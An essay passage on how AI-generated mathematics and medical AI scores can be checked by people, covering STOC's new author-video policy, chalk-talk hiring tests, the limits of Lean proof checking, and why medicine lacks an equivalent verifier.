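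In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues against keeping AI away from mathematical problems. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value the slow process of running experiments. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he says, then withholding AI harms the public, and if they don't, paying people to work on them is hard to justify. He also points out that anyone can study an AI-written proof, and that mathematicians gave their top prizes for solving old problems until machines began to solve them.

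Juhász's argument is convincing against a ban, which some mathematicians want but the declaration doesn't include. It is weaker against the demand for time and care. A cure can help a patient who knows nothing about it, but most theorems help nobody until someone understands them well enough to use them. That someone could eventually be another AI system, which would weaken this reply. Juhász also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics. He and the medallists disagree mostly about whether that ability will survive if AI companies carry on as they are.

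### Testing whether authors understand their own papers

Conferences and universities can change what they reward, even though they can't slow AI down. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has new rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it possible to solve an important open problem without understanding it or why anyone cares about it, and that a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions.

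Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the ideas behind it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organisers had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and STOC now lists 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 690 hours to watch, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee could feasibly watch them all, but nobody has to. The larger weakness is that authors may use AI to prepare the talk, and someone who has memorised a good script can seem to understand a proof as long as nobody can interrupt.

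*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more rigorously how well candidates understand those works, for instance through a "chalk talk" at a blackboard, where the audience can ask why a step is needed or what would happen if an assumption changed. According to *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* (Huiberts), similar limits are already common in Europe, where hiring committees often read three papers chosen by the applicant.

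Hospitals could copy the blackboard test. A cardiologist who had to explain to colleagues why she agreed with an EchoNext score would find it hard to hide that she hadn't read the ECG. But the test takes experts' time, and the people asking the questions have to understand the subject themselves.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

In the terms used earlier for reviewers, Lean catches every wrong step (d = 1) and, once it has a complete formal proof, never overrides a correct one (f = 0). No human overseer comes close to these rates. The remaining errors are in what people ask Lean to check.

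Idrissi points out that somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended mathematics. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers to contradict the claim. It also follows conventions that can surprise a reader, such as defining 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, so a theorem that involves subtraction may not mean what it seems to. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean will accept without proof, although it will list the axioms a theorem uses if asked.

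Reading a theorem's statement is far less work than reading its proof. For VP ≠ VNP, a person needs to check the definitions of a circuit, a permanent and a few other things, and can leave the rest of the 73,000 lines to Lean. But that person has to know what the definitions should be. An AI system can help, but one that misinterpreted the question may make the same mistake when checking its own formal version.

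People also have to decide which results deserve attention. Braverman argues that most theorems have no direct practical use and matter because people value them. The new spanning tree algorithm, for example, will save hardly any time in practice, because the best earlier method that avoided random choices was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist. It matters because people had wanted to know for decades whether the last gap could be closed.

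Braverman thinks mathematicians acquired the judgement for such decisions over years of learning to prove things. The next generation may not get that practice. The declaration explains that advisers often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and a student who can get the answer from a model overnight may never develop them. This would be never-skilling, and existing professors would notice no change in their own abilities. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a mathematician who had left for an AI company told an audience of about 150 people at Berkeley, many of them students, that their profession might not exist when they graduated. The audience reacted angrily, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

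Students could still prove known theorems as an exercise, just as chess players solve puzzles that an engine can solve instantly, but they will need a reason to spend years training. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student, asks employers to announce now which activities they will reward, so that students know what to practise. Braverman argues that the public has a reason to keep training them, because people with mathematical training throughout government, industry and ordinary life are a defence against society deferring blindly to machines.

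### Why medicine has no equivalent check

Lean can check a proof because the axioms, definitions and steps in the file are enough to determine whether the theorem follows. A low EchoNext score, by contrast, is a claim about one patient's heart. No program can confirm it from the ECG and the score alone, because together they don't determine whether that heart is diseased.

A programmer could use a proof assistant to prove some properties of EchoNext's software, such as that a tiny change in the ECG never changes the score by more than a certain amount. To prove that EchoNext detects heart disease, someone would first have to write down exactly how disease changes an ECG. Cardiologists can't do that, which is why a model had to be trained to detect it.

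A mathematician can run Lean on every proof a model produces, and a stronger model doesn't make the check less reliable. Medicine's closest equivalent to a proof checker is another measurement, in this case an echocardiogram, but a hospital can't scan every patient with a low score. Treatment decisions are even harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.
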